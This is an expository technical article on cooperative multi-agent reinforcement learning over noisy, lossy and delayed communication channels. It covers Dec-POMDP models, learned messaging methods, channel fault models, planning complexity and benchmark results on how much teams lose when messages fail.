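# Learning to communicate over noisy, delayed and lossy channels in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

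## Agents with partial views and faulty links

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents are the decision-making programs behind robots, vehicles or game characters. In cooperative MARL, they all work for the same reward. Each agent usually observes only part of the environment. For example, a warehouse robot detects only what is within range of its own sensors, and a car at a junction can't detect traffic behind a building. Agents can fill such gaps by sending each other messages. Foerster, Assael and colleagues note in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and none can observe the full state of the environment.

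Most of this research has assumed that links deliver every message instantly and intact, but radio links do not. Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, put packet loss between robots at 5–30% and latency at 50–500 milliseconds. Retransmission reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, point out that an agent has to act within a fixed time, so it can fit in only a few attempts before each decision.

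Research on faulty links came late. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) sorts practical constraints into limited bandwidth, noisy channels and shared media. It lists two systems under noisy channels and has no category for lost or delayed messages. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) still puts delay under "niche approaches" and describes imperfect communication as less studied so far.

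### The decision problem

In a simple example with two agents, A sees a bit that flips with probability q = 0.1 at each time step, and B must name the bit's current value without seeing it. The team scores 1 if B is right and 0 otherwise. Without messages, B can only guess, so the average score is 0.5, the no-communication floor. If A can send the bit and it arrives intact within the same step, B is always right and the score is 1, the ideal-link ceiling.

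Researchers usually model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The definition in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) includes a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a set of states, each of which fully describes the world at one moment. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the joint action a, made up of one action from each agent, turns state s into state s′. An observation function gives the probability of each joint observation that may follow, and each agent receives only its own part of it. A reward function R(s, a) gives the team one number per step. In the example, the state is the bit, A observes it, B observes nothing, and B's action is the guess. The bit changes at the same rate whatever either agent does.

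The reward is what makes the problem cooperative. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as R¹ = R² = … = Rᴺ = R: every agent receives the same number, whoever earned it. The agents try to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It can equal 1 when the task ends after a fixed number of steps, which Amato calls the horizon.

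The joint policy π consists of one policy per agent. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In a Dec-POMDP, this rule can depend on the agent's history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Some researchers use simpler policies that react only to the latest observation. Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, which matters a good deal when messages are lost.

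When agents can communicate, each one picks a message as well as an action at every step. A channel, the rule that turns the messages sent into the messages received, determines what reaches the others. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate over Imperfect Channels* (Weil, Ekinci and colleagues, 2023), a message sent at one step becomes available at the next, so an agent chooses its action from πᵢ(aₜ | oₜ, Mₜ₋₁), where oₜ is its current observation and Mₜ₋₁ holds whatever got through from the step before. The agents have individual rewards, and training maximises the average return. Messages affect the environment only through the receivers' actions.

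A team with partial views and faulty links can still be modeled as a Dec-POMDP. *Effective Communications* (2021) treats the noisy channel as part of the environment and each message as part of its sender's action. What arrives is then part of the receiver's observation. This enlarges the sets of actions and observations, and finding the best joint policy remains intractable in general.

Most teams learn under centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use any information, including the true state, every agent's observations and the weights of every network. After training, each agent acts without this shared information. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), for example, the algorithm has access to the global state and all local histories, but each learned policy can depend only on its own agent's history.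 Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the idea, and describes two common forms. In one, the agents' separate value estimates are combined into a joint estimate, which training corrects as a whole. In the other, a central critic with more information than any single agent evaluates every agent's actions.

In teams that communicate, an agent's history includes the messages it receives, and Hu and colleagues stress that these messages are then the only way teammates influence one another's decisions. Another advantage of the simulator during training is that the message sent is available even when the receiver got nothing.

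### How a message acquires a meaning

At the start of learning no message means anything. A could use "1" for 1, or "1" for 0; either convention works if B adopts it too. Let α measure how strongly A's message depends on the bit: the probability that A sends "1" when the bit is 1, minus the probability that it does so when the bit is 0. Let β measure in the same way how strongly B's guess follows the message. Over a perfect link the average score is

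1/2 + αβ/2

The score is 1 when α = β = 1 or α = β = −1. When both are zero, neither agent can improve the score by changing alone. If B ignores the message, the score is 0.5 whatever A sends. Foerster and colleagues make the general point that a useful message brings a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly, and that otherwise the sender learns to stop sending it.

The simpler of the two methods, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats the message as an extra action. Each agent learns separate Q-values, which estimate the return that will follow each choice, for its ordinary actions and its messages. With |U| actions and |M| messages, the network then needs |U| + |M| outputs instead of |U| × |M|. The agent usually sends the message with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and adjusts the estimate using the reward it receives, which is its only feedback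 on the message.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender more detailed feedback. During training, the message is a vector of real numbers that passes directly from the sender's network into the receiver's. The receiver's error is the gap between the return it predicted and the one it should have predicted. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight in a network contributed to an error, continues through the message into the sender's network. The sender therefore learns which way each number in the message should have moved. At execution, the agents turn each number into a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if not.

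Foerster and colleagues analyse a small game that shows why passing gradients from receiver to sender helps. Each of two agents sees a random binary digit, the first sends one bit to the second, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on both digits and the second agent's action. Before a protocol exists, the rewards for any message average to zero, so RIAL's sender has nothing to learn from. The gradient that DIAL passes back depends on the receiver's own digit and action, and the positive and negative cases no longer cancel.

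Their experiments also favoured DIAL over RIAL. In the switch riddle, prisoners visit a room one at a time and must work out from a single light switch when all of them have been there. With three prisoners, every method learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that each trained a separate network did no better than agents without communication. In a game in which two agents had to tell each other a handwritten digit one bit at a time, RIAL failed to learn and DIAL reached the optimum. These tasks are small, but the preference for training messages by gradients spread. In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, 22 systems use gradients from the receivers and ten use reward.

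CommNet, the system of Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, is an early example of the gradient approach. Each agent j holds a vector hⱼ that summarises what it knows, and receives the average of the others' vectors,

cⱼ = (1/(J − 1)) Σ hₖ, summed over all k ≠ j,

where J is the number of agents. The agent updates its own vector from both and may repeat the exchange before it acts.

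The gradient approach requires derivatives to pass from the receiver back to the sender during training. Channels that flip bits and messages made of discrete symbols both block these derivatives, so researchers use approximate gradients.

### What a channel can do to a message

Noise alters the content of a message. In the simplest model, each bit b flips independently with probability e. The receiver gets b ⊕ n, where n is 1 with probability e and 0 otherwise, and ⊕ reverses b when n is 1. With e = 0.1, B is right 90% of the time. Remembering earlier bits does not help here. The bit changes so often that even a long run of identical messages leaves B slightly less than 90% sure of the next value before the next message arrives. That message is 90% reliable, so B should follow it even when it contradicts the earlier ones.

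The usual model for real-valued messages is additive Gaussian noise, in which the receiver gets m + n, where m is the message and n is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If A sends +1 or −1 and B decodes the message by its sign, σ = 0.78 gives the same 10% error rate. A could make the noise negligible by sending larger numbers, so the model makes sense only with a limit on signal strength.

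Foerster and colleagues use this kind of noise for another purpose, to train agents that can later switch to sending bits with little loss. During training they replace each message m with Logistic(N(m, σ)), which adds Gaussian noise and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. The noise blurs values in the middle of the range, so the sender learns to use two well-separated ones. They found the noise essential for success, but since they use it as a training device, their results are little evidence of how DIAL would perform on a noisy radio link.

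Packet loss removes the whole message. In the basic model, every link from one agent to another drops each message independently with probability p, the loss rate. Real systems often turn noise into loss. Hu and colleagues explain that each packet carries an error-detecting code and the receiver discards any packet that fails the check, so a message arrives intact or not at all. An eight-bit message over a link with e = 0.1 survives with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so a perfect check turns the noisy link into one that loses 57% of its packets.

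If B tosses a coin whenever a message is missing, it scores 1 − p/2, which is again 0.90 for p = 0.2. But B can tell when a message is missing, whereas it could not tell when a bit had flipped. If it instead repeats the last value it received, which is probably still correct, it scores 0.976. This small example illustrates Amato's warning about policies that react only to the current step, which lose most of the benefit the link could still provide.

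Losses on real links often come in runs, for instance while an obstacle stands between two robots. The Gilbert–Elliott model produces such runs by letting the channel switch between a good state, in which it drops messages with probability p_g, and a bad state, in which it drops them with the higher probability p_b. Write P_gb for the chance per step of going from good to bad and P_bg for the chance of going back. The average loss rate, in the notation of Talli, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding*, is then

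p̄ = (p_b P_gb + p_g P_bg) / (P_gb + P_bg)

A bad spell lasts 1/P_bg steps on average, and a good spell lasts 1/P_gb. Talli and colleagues mistakenly swap these two durations, but *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) gives them correctly.

Bursty losses can lower B's score even when the average loss rate stays the same. Suppose the good state loses nothing, the bad state loses everything, P_gb = 0.05 and P_bg = 0.2. The loss rate is still 0.2, and B still scores 0.90 if it tosses a coin when a message is lost. But a run of losses now lasts five steps on average, compared with 1/(1 − p) = 1.25 steps under independent loss. If B instead repeats the last value it received, its score drops from 0.976 to 0.944 because that value has more time to go out of date. The bursty channel on which Hu and colleagues test their method lengthens the runs by a factor of only 1.43, compared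 with four here.

Bursts also make repeating messages, the most obvious remedy, less effective. Bansal and Gangwani send each message twice, which reduces the loss rate from p to p² if the two losses are independent. That is a drop from 0.2 to 0.04 in the example, but only from 0.8 to 0.64 on a very bad link. When the channel is in a bad state that drops every packet, it drops both copies. A second copy can still help if the bad state lets some packets through, and Bansal and Gangwani report that theirs did help on a Gilbert–Elliott channel.

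Under delay the message arrives intact but describes the past. With a fixed delay of d steps, B's information is right if the bit has changed an even number of times since A read it, which has probability

(1 + (1 − 2q)ᵈ)/2

B scores 0.90 at one step and 0.66 at five. Bansal and Gangwani estimate that 500 milliseconds amounts to 10–15 decision steps, and at ten steps B scores 0.55, barely above the floor.

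Delay can also vary. Talli and colleagues draw a random delay Dₜ for each message and round it up to whole time slots, d = ⌈Dₜ/Δt⌉, where Δt is the length of a slot. Messages may then arrive out of order, so the receiver needs a time stamp to tell which is newest. Bansal and Gangwani model agents whose clocks are out of sync by giving each agent's information a random age, uniform between zero and some maximum. If the age of B's information is uniform between zero and ten steps, B scores 0.71 on average. B scores 0.66 if the age is fixed at the same mean of five steps, so the score depends on more than the mean delay.

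Flips at 0.1, losses at 0.2 and a delay of one step all produce a score of 0.90 because each weakens the connection between A's bit and B's guess by the same factor, κ = 0.8. The score becomes 1/2 + καβ/2, where κ is 1 − 2e for flips, 1 − p for losses if B guesses by coin toss when the bit is lost, and (1 − 2q)ᵈ for delay. κ also multiplies the gain from any small improvement in α or β, so in this example a faulty link makes a protocol both less useful and slower to discover.

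Unlike the other faults, collisions are caused by the agents themselves, so the loss rate depends on the team's policy, and an agent that sends more makes its teammates' messages more likely to be lost. The channel of Weil and colleagues has C slots per step. A message of size φ occupies φ neighbouring slots, starting at a random multiple of φ, and when two messages overlap the channel drops both. If all N agents send messages of the same size, there are K = ⌊C/φ⌋ possible positions, and a given message survives with probability (1 − 1/K)ᴺ⁻¹. For four agents and eight slots, that is 0.67 at size 1, 0.42 at size 2 and 0.125 at size 4. If A shared such a channel with three other senders of single bits, a B that tossed a coin whenever A's message was lost would score 0.83.

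### Where researchers test

Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the traffic junction task. Cars enter a 14 × 14 grid from four directions and follow fixed routes through a crossing. At each step, a car either moves one cell or brakes. Each collision carries a penalty of 10 points. To discourage waiting, each car also receives a penalty at every step, equal to 0.01 points times the number of steps it has been on the road. An episode fails if any two cars collide. In the original version, a car sees the 3 × 3 cells around it, and CommNet's best version failed in 1.6% of episodes, compared with 9.4% without communication. Weil and colleagues use a smaller junction with up to five cars, none of which can see the others' positions. In their version, about 30% of episodes were free of crashes without messages, compared with 97% over an unlimited channel. Scores from different versions of the junction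 are therefore not comparable.

The multi-agent particle environments (MPE) are simpler. Discs move about a plane, and in one task they have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In another task, which resembles the example of A and B, a listener has to move to a target landmark that only a stationary speaker can identify.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is the most demanding of the usual tests. Each agent controls one unit in a battle against an army run by the game, sees only a circle around that unit, and shares a reward for damage, kills and victory. The scenarios differ widely in how much they depend on messages. In the results of Hu and colleagues, a team of three agents, each able to fight one enemy alone, won 93.0% of battles with perfect communication and 70.9% with none. In the corridor scenario, the figures were 57.9% and 6.1%. Hu and colleagues measured performance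 without communication by silencing a team that had learned to rely on messages, whereas Weil and colleagues trained a separate team without them. A team trained without messages can score higher because it has learned to manage without them, so a communication method can look better when compared with a silenced team.

### Reliability at the price of freshness

The usual answer to noise is repetition. Suppose that A's link flips bits at a rate of 0.1 and carries one bit per step. A takes one reading and sends it in three successive steps, and B goes by the majority. The vote is correct if at least two copies arrive unharmed:

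0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

As a communication link this is a clear improvement, from 10% errors to under 3%. But the reading is two steps old when the third copy arrives, and by then the bit has the same value as before with probability only 0.82. B is right if the vote is correct and the bit is the same, or if the vote is wrong and the bit now differs:

0.972 × 0.82 + 0.028 × 0.18 ≈ 0.80

B scores 0.90 when it acts on fresh single bits, despite their errors. With voting, it scores 0.80 at best. If B relies on each vote until the next three copies arrive, it acts on readings two, three and four steps old and averages 0.75.

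The loss comes from making B wait for all three copies. If the link could carry them in a single step, B would get the full 0.972. Repetition would also help if the bit changed more slowly. With a probability of change of 0.01 per step, the vote over three copies would score 0.95 once they had all arrived, compared with 0.90 if B used only the newest bit. Even then, A would do better to send a new reading every step and let B take a majority vote over the last three, which would score 0.96 and could be updated at every step.

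## Why unreliable communication makes joint decisions hard to compute

Even with an exact model of the environment and every link, a planner may be unable to compute the best joint policy. A single agent that sees the full state can find its best policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent has only partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known exact algorithms can take exponential time.

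A team's problem is harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, and Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

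Joint decisions are hard to compute because each agent has its own history of observations. An agent acting alone can reduce its history to a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A team member generally can't, because its best action also depends on what its teammates will do, and they act on histories it has not seen. Its policy must therefore specify an action for every possible history. With two possible observations per step, an agent can have 2,046 different histories over ten steps. If it also has two actions to choose from, it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies.

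The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to fill an n × n grid with square tiles when only certain types may lie next to each other. The environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. The team loses a point if the cells are the same and the tiles differ, if the cells are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if the wrong tile is in the top left corner. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both policies contain the same complete, valid tiling. Forty steps are enough to pick two cells from a grid of over a million, so a small task can contain a very large puzzle. If the agents could tell each other their cells, they would only need to find two tiles that fit.

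### When messages are free, and when they have a price

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, extend the Dec-POMDP with messages that have a price. At each step, every agent observes, sends a message, takes in the others' messages and acts. The team's reward is

R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ),

where σ is the set of messages and R_Σ, the reward for sending them, is zero or negative.

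If messages are free, sharing every observation is at least as good as any other communication policy. Agents that have every observation can work out which messages another policy would have sent, and then act as they would have under that policy. Because all agents then have the same history, the team becomes a single decision maker with partial observations, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. If the observations together identify the state, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

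When the penalty for sending a message can take any value, the problem is NEXP-complete again. The proof relies on the special case of teams that can't send messages, so it doesn't show that a small penalty makes planning hard. Similarly, proving that planning is hard when every message is lost doesn't show how hard it is at a loss rate of 0.05.

Some teams have an easier problem even without messages. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-complete if the observations together identify the state and each agent's actions affect only its own part of the environment. A computer can check a solution to an NP-complete problem in polynomial time but may not be able to find one that fast. An agent in such a team can act on its current local state instead of its whole history, which keeps its policy short. Robots that push the same box don't meet the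 condition on actions, because each robot's pushes affect the box for the others.

### Planning for late messages

Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives instantly and correctly. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis (2008), in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays*, allow messages to arrive late. They build on Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2007), in *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication*, who studied a delay of exactly one step. In that case, every agent knows the joint history up to the previous step and lacks only its teammates' latest observations. Each agent therefore needs only a rule βᵢ that maps its own latest observation to an action. With two observations and two actions there are four such rules, however long the episode has lasted. The value of a joint action a at the shared belief b is

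Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + max_β Σₒ P(o | b, a) Q(b′, β(o)),

where o is the next joint observation, b′ is the belief it leads to, and β(o) is the joint action that the agents' rules produce.

For random delays, let p₀ be the probability that all observations arrive before the agents have to act. Spaan and colleagues then use

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + p₀F₀(b, a) + (1 − p₀)F₁(b, a),

where F₀ is the expected future reward if the observations arrive in time and F₁ is the expected future reward if they arrive one step late. This is exact if no delay exceeds one step. With longer delays, the cost of an exact solution grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. A planner can add the messages in transit to the state, but the agents still don't know what is in them.

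During longer outages, Spaan and colleagues have the agents go back to the last joint history they all knew. Each agent calculates how likely every continuation of that history is and picks the joint action with the best average value across them. All agents do the same calculation, so their actions match, but each agent ignores everything it has observed since that history ended.

In one test, two robots had to meet in a corner of a maze. A policy computed for instant communication did much worse when messages were always late, but a policy computed for p₀ = 0.5 did well at every value of p₀ tested. In a smaller maze, each move carried a penalty of 0.10 on the clockwise route and 0.15 on the other. When communication was equally good everywhere, the robots went clockwise, scoring 5.73 with instant messages and 2.61 with late ones. When messages were late only on the clockwise route, the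 robots took the other route despite its higher penalty and scored 5.22.

### Planning on what everyone knows

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a more general method, the common-information approach. They divide what an agent knows into common information, which every agent has, and private information. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information and gives each agent a prescription, a rule that maps its private information to an action. The coordinator is a single decision maker, so the planner can work backwards from the last step as it would for one agent. No real coordinator is needed, because each agent can do the same calculation and apply its own prescription. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists delayed and periodic sharing among the cases researchers had solved with variations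 of the approach.

The method works best when agents have little private information. Suppose an agent observes one bit per step and has two actions. After k steps without sharing, its private information can take 2ᵏ values, so the coordinator has 2^(2ᵏ) prescriptions to choose from. That is 4 after one step, 256 after three and over four billion after five. In the earlier bursty example, a bad spell lasts five steps on average.

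### Who knows what, and when

Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, apply the common-information approach to agents that learn what to share. At each step, the agents observe and then share whatever a fixed protocol requires, for example all observations from the step before. Liu and colleagues call this baseline sharing. Each agent then chooses which further items from its private history to reveal, at a cost κ, after which the agents act and receive a common reward r. They try to maximise

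J = E[ Σₕ (rₕ − κₕ) ]

over the H steps of an episode. The items have fixed meanings, so the agents don't have to invent a code as they do in DIAL.

How hard the problem is depends on its information structure, which specifies what each agent knows at each step. Take two robots, A and B, that push the same box:

- In a **classical** structure, every later decision maker knows everything that earlier ones knew. This is the case if the robots share all observations instantly.
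- In a **quasi-classical** structure, an agent must know what an earlier decision maker knew only if that earlier decision can affect the agent's information. This is the case if the robots share observations one step late. When B sees that A has moved the box, B also receives the observations on which A acted.
- Any other structure is **non-classical**. If observations arrive two steps late, B sees the box in its new place before it learns what A had seen. A can then use the push as a signal, and the planner has to consider what B will infer from it.

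The bit in the earlier example changes at the same rate whatever the agents do, so sharing its readings after any fixed delay gives a quasi-classical structure.

Liu and colleagues assume throughout that the agents' joint observations are informative. For some γ > 0, any two beliefs b₁ and b₂ about the state must lead to observation probabilities that differ by at least γ‖b₁ − b₂‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. They then prove that the problem can remain hard if any one of four further conditions fails:

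| Condition | Meaning | Hardness without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-classical baseline sharing | An agent knows what earlier agents knew if their decisions affect its information | PSPACE-hard |
| Sharing decisions based on common information | Private information plays no part in choosing which items to reveal | NP-hard |
| No use of ineffective actions | Agents ignore past actions that could not affect the state | NP-hard |
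| Informative observations without any one agent | The remaining agents' joint observations still distinguish any two beliefs | PSPACE-hard |

In the proof for non-classical structures, one of three agents has a hard single-agent problem. Sharing anything incurs a penalty of 1, but the total reward can't exceed 1/2, so the best team shares nothing and that agent has to solve its problem alone.

The condition on sharing decisions is severe. An agent may reveal a private observation, but its decision to do so may not depend on what it observed. In the earlier example, A could not save messages by sending the bit only when it has changed.

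When the conditions hold, the planner splits each step into a sharing step and an acting step. It adds to the common information any influential actions that the agents can reconstruct from what they all know. The belief based on common information then no longer depends on the policies that the agents followed earlier, so the planner doesn't have to consider every possible past policy. Finally, it discards old common information, which matters less when new observations are informative, and works backwards from the last step. The resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most

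4Hε_r + 4H²ε_z,

where ε_r is the error in predicted rewards and ε_z is the error in predicting what the agents will share next.

Liu and colleagues list eight baseline protocols for which this takes quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial functions, such as n^(log n), grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. If the agents have to learn the model from experience, they also need a quasi-polynomial number of samples. Seven of the eight protocols require extra structure, such as a reward that is a sum of separate terms for each agent, to make prescriptions easy to choose at each step.

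Liu and colleagues ran experiments on two small tasks, with one-step delayed sharing as the baseline. In Dec-Tiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. Over ten steps, the team scored 3.31 with baseline sharing alone, 3.69 with a penalty of 0.01 deducted for each extra item shared, and 3.87 with full sharing and no penalty. In Grid3x3, where two agents move about a small grid, the corresponding scores were 0.73, 1.03 and 0.15. Pynadath and Tambe proved that extra information can't hurt an optimal team when there is no penalty for sharing it, so the algorithm must have missed much better policies for full sharing in Grid3x3. Liu and colleagues conclude that communication raises the team's score, but full sharing in Grid3x3 is an exception at both eight and ten steps. They did not test lossy links.

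### What a lost message takes away

In Liu and colleagues' model, anything an agent shares reaches all the others and becomes common information. The coordinated attack problem shows why a lossy link can't guarantee this. Two generals camp on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

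In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) prove that no number of messages is enough to guarantee a coordinated attack. Suppose the generals attack after a certain number of messages have arrived. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the receiver must attack even if that message is lost, so the message was unnecessary. The same argument eliminates the message before it, and eventually all of them. The generals would then have to attack without exchanging any messages, which is impossible because B can't join an attack it hasn't heard of.

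The generals lack common knowledge of the attack. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of this knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that if delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages, as the time on a shared clock can. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes the result as showing that the delivery of a message can never become common knowledge.

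A team that maximises expected reward doesn't need the certainty that this theorem is about. Suppose that a joint attack earns 1, a lone attack earns −2, and A sends one message over a link with a loss rate of 0.2. If A always attacks and B attacks only if it receives the message, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is better than never attacking. If A sends five copies and the losses are independent, the expected reward rises to 0.999. A team can therefore coordinate well despite message loss, but loss undermines planning methods that need exact common information.

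Spaan and colleagues' method, for instance, has agents follow one rule if the observations arrived in time and another if they did not. If A's message reaches B but B's reply is lost, B may follow the first rule while A follows the second, and their actions may not fit together. Spaan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on agents being able to establish common knowledge of their observations.

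The guarantees of Liu and colleagues don't carry over to links that fail independently. In a team of four with a loss rate of 0.2 on each link, one agent's broadcast reaches all three teammates with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, and all four broadcasts reach everyone with probability 0.8¹² = 0.07. An observation that reaches only some teammates is neither private nor common, so the model cannot represent it. Loss can also make a quasi-classical structure non-classical, for example when B sees that A has moved the box but never receives the observations on which A acted. This doesn't prove that planning for lossy links is always intractable, since the hardness proof for non-classical structures depends on high sharing costs.

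The guarantees can still apply if retransmission delivers every message to every agent by a fixed deadline. When several agents' actions affect the state, the listed protocols require observations to arrive within one step. They allow longer delays only if no agent affects the state, or if one agent controls it and shares its own observations immediately.

Rare missed deadlines can lower the average return only slightly. Rewards and sharing costs each lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the return over H steps lies between −H and H. If δ is the probability that at least one message in an episode misses its deadline, a policy computed for perfect sharing loses at most 2Hδ on average. If two agents each send one message per step for ten steps, and one message in 10,000 fails, δ is at most 0.002 and the average drop in return is at most 0.04. If messages are instead lost with probability 0.2, all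 twenty arrive in only about 1% of episodes, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

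## How much a team loses when its messages fail

Planning theory gives no useful bound at high loss rates, so researchers measure the damage instead. They train a team on perfect links, make the links fail and record the new score. Interpreting that score takes both the ideal-link ceiling and the no-communication floor. A team that drops from 80% to 75% wins has lost little if it would win only 20% of the time in silence. If it would win 75% in silence, it has lost everything its messages were worth. The share of the messages' benefit that survives is

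(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This measure is 1 if the failures don't reduce the team's performance, 0 if the team does only as well as it would without messages, and negative if it does worse than that.

Hu and colleagues, who also test ways of predicting missing messages, report all three scores for StarCraft teams trained on perfect links. At a loss rate of 0.9, an agent without protection leaves out the messages that do not arrive. Its network normally takes a weighted average of the whole team's messages, so when some are lost, the weight is divided among the rest, including the agent's own. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

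| Scenario | Wins, all messages arrive | Wins, 90% lost | Wins, none arrive | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 81.8% | 74.3% | 51.6% | 75% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 93.0% | 81.4% | 70.9% | 48% |
| 2s3z | 80.8% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 37% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 39.3% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 17% |
| corridor | 57.9% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 14% |

At the same loss rate, the 8m team loses a quarter of the benefit of communication and the corridor team loses six-sevenths. The number of messages that get through does not explain the difference. An agent in 8m has seven teammates and hears from at least one of them in 52% of steps, while an agent in corridor has five and hears from at least one in 41% of steps.

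The tasks themselves probably explain why losing messages hurts a team more in corridor than in 8m. In 8m, eight marines with guns face eight identical enemies. A marine that receives no messages can still shoot at any enemy in range, and a team without messages wins half its battles. In corridor, six close-combat fighters face 24 weaker enemies, and a good way to win is to block a narrow passage together. If one fighter is out of place, enemies can get through the gap and surround the rest. Hu and colleagues label both scenarios "strong cooperation", so the label doesn't predict the damage well. In 3s_vs_3z, the one scenario they label "weak", the team loses a larger share of the benefit of communication than in 8m.

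Without the floor, the team on 8m would also look robust, since it keeps 91% of its ideal win rate, but it keeps 63% with no messages at all. The last column may still overstate robustness, because the floor comes from teams that trained with messages and then lost them. If a team trained without messages won 13.5% of its corridor battles, the messages that still get through at 90% loss would add nothing to the win rate.

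### Worse than silence

In the particle task Simple_Tag, three predators with a limited field of view chase a prey that follows a fixed rule, and all three earn a reward whenever one of them touches it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) trained a team on perfect links and then made message loss depend on the distance between agents. The average reward fell from 75.9 with perfect links to 19.5 under light loss, 10.9 under medium loss and 1.5 under heavy loss.

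A second team of predators, trained without messages, scored 71.2 under heavy loss and 5.2 when all messages arrived, which contradicts the obvious reading that the predators needed their messages. The study describes this team as operating without communication, but messages must have reached it during the tests, because its score changed with the channel. The best available estimate of the floor is therefore 71.2, the team's score when it received almost no messages, as in training.

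That puts the floor only 4.7 points below the ceiling. The study averaged over 100 episodes, and the rewards varied so much between them that each of these averages is uncertain by about seven points. Messages may thus have been worth almost nothing to these teams, and yet losing them cost the first team nearly its whole score. The other three tasks show the same reversal:

| Task | Trained with messages: all arrive | Trained with messages: heavy loss | Trained without: all arrive | Trained without: heavy loss |
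|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple_Tag | 75.9 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 71.2 |
| Simple_Spread | −138.7 | −191.9 | −194.9 | −169.6 |
| Simple_Reference | 51.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 41.0 |
| Simple_Adversary | −6.7 | −45.3 | −75.5 | −7.8 |

Each team does well on the kind of input it trained on and badly on the other kind. This is partly because the study represents a lost message by multiplying it by zero, so the receiver gets a row of zeros and no sign that anything is missing. A network trained on perfect links has rarely if ever received such a row and processes it as a real message.

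The second team has the opposite problem. The first layer of an agent's network computes

W_o o + W_m m + b,

where o is the observation, m the incoming messages, b a constant, and W_o and W_m are weights. Each training update to W_m is proportional to m. If m was always zero during training, W_m never moved from its random starting values. When real messages arrive, these weights add arbitrary numbers to everything the agent has learned to compute from its own observation.

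The second team's low scores are better evidence of what happens when a network receives input it has never learned to use than of communication being critical in these tasks, which is how the study interprets them. This calls for some caution, however, because the study used a single random seed, and another training run could turn out differently. The recovery was also much weaker in larger teams. Under heavy loss, the score rose only from 6.2 to 11.1 with six predators and from 7.2 to 17.5 with nine. This may be because more teammates in a larger team are close enough for their messages to get through, but the study did not test this.

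Distance also did far more damage than a channel that switched at random between one good state and several bad ones. On that channel, the Simple_Tag team trained with messages still scored 54.4 at the heaviest setting. The study suggests the average loss may have been too low, or the bad spells too short, to disrupt episodes of only 25 steps.

### Why the score falls

Failed messages can lower a team's score because agents lack information, receive input unlike anything in training, or act on different information from their teammates. These effects can't be separated using a single score.

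The loss that remains even if every agent handles silence as well as possible comes from missing information. In the example of A and B, B has to guess a bit that never arrived.

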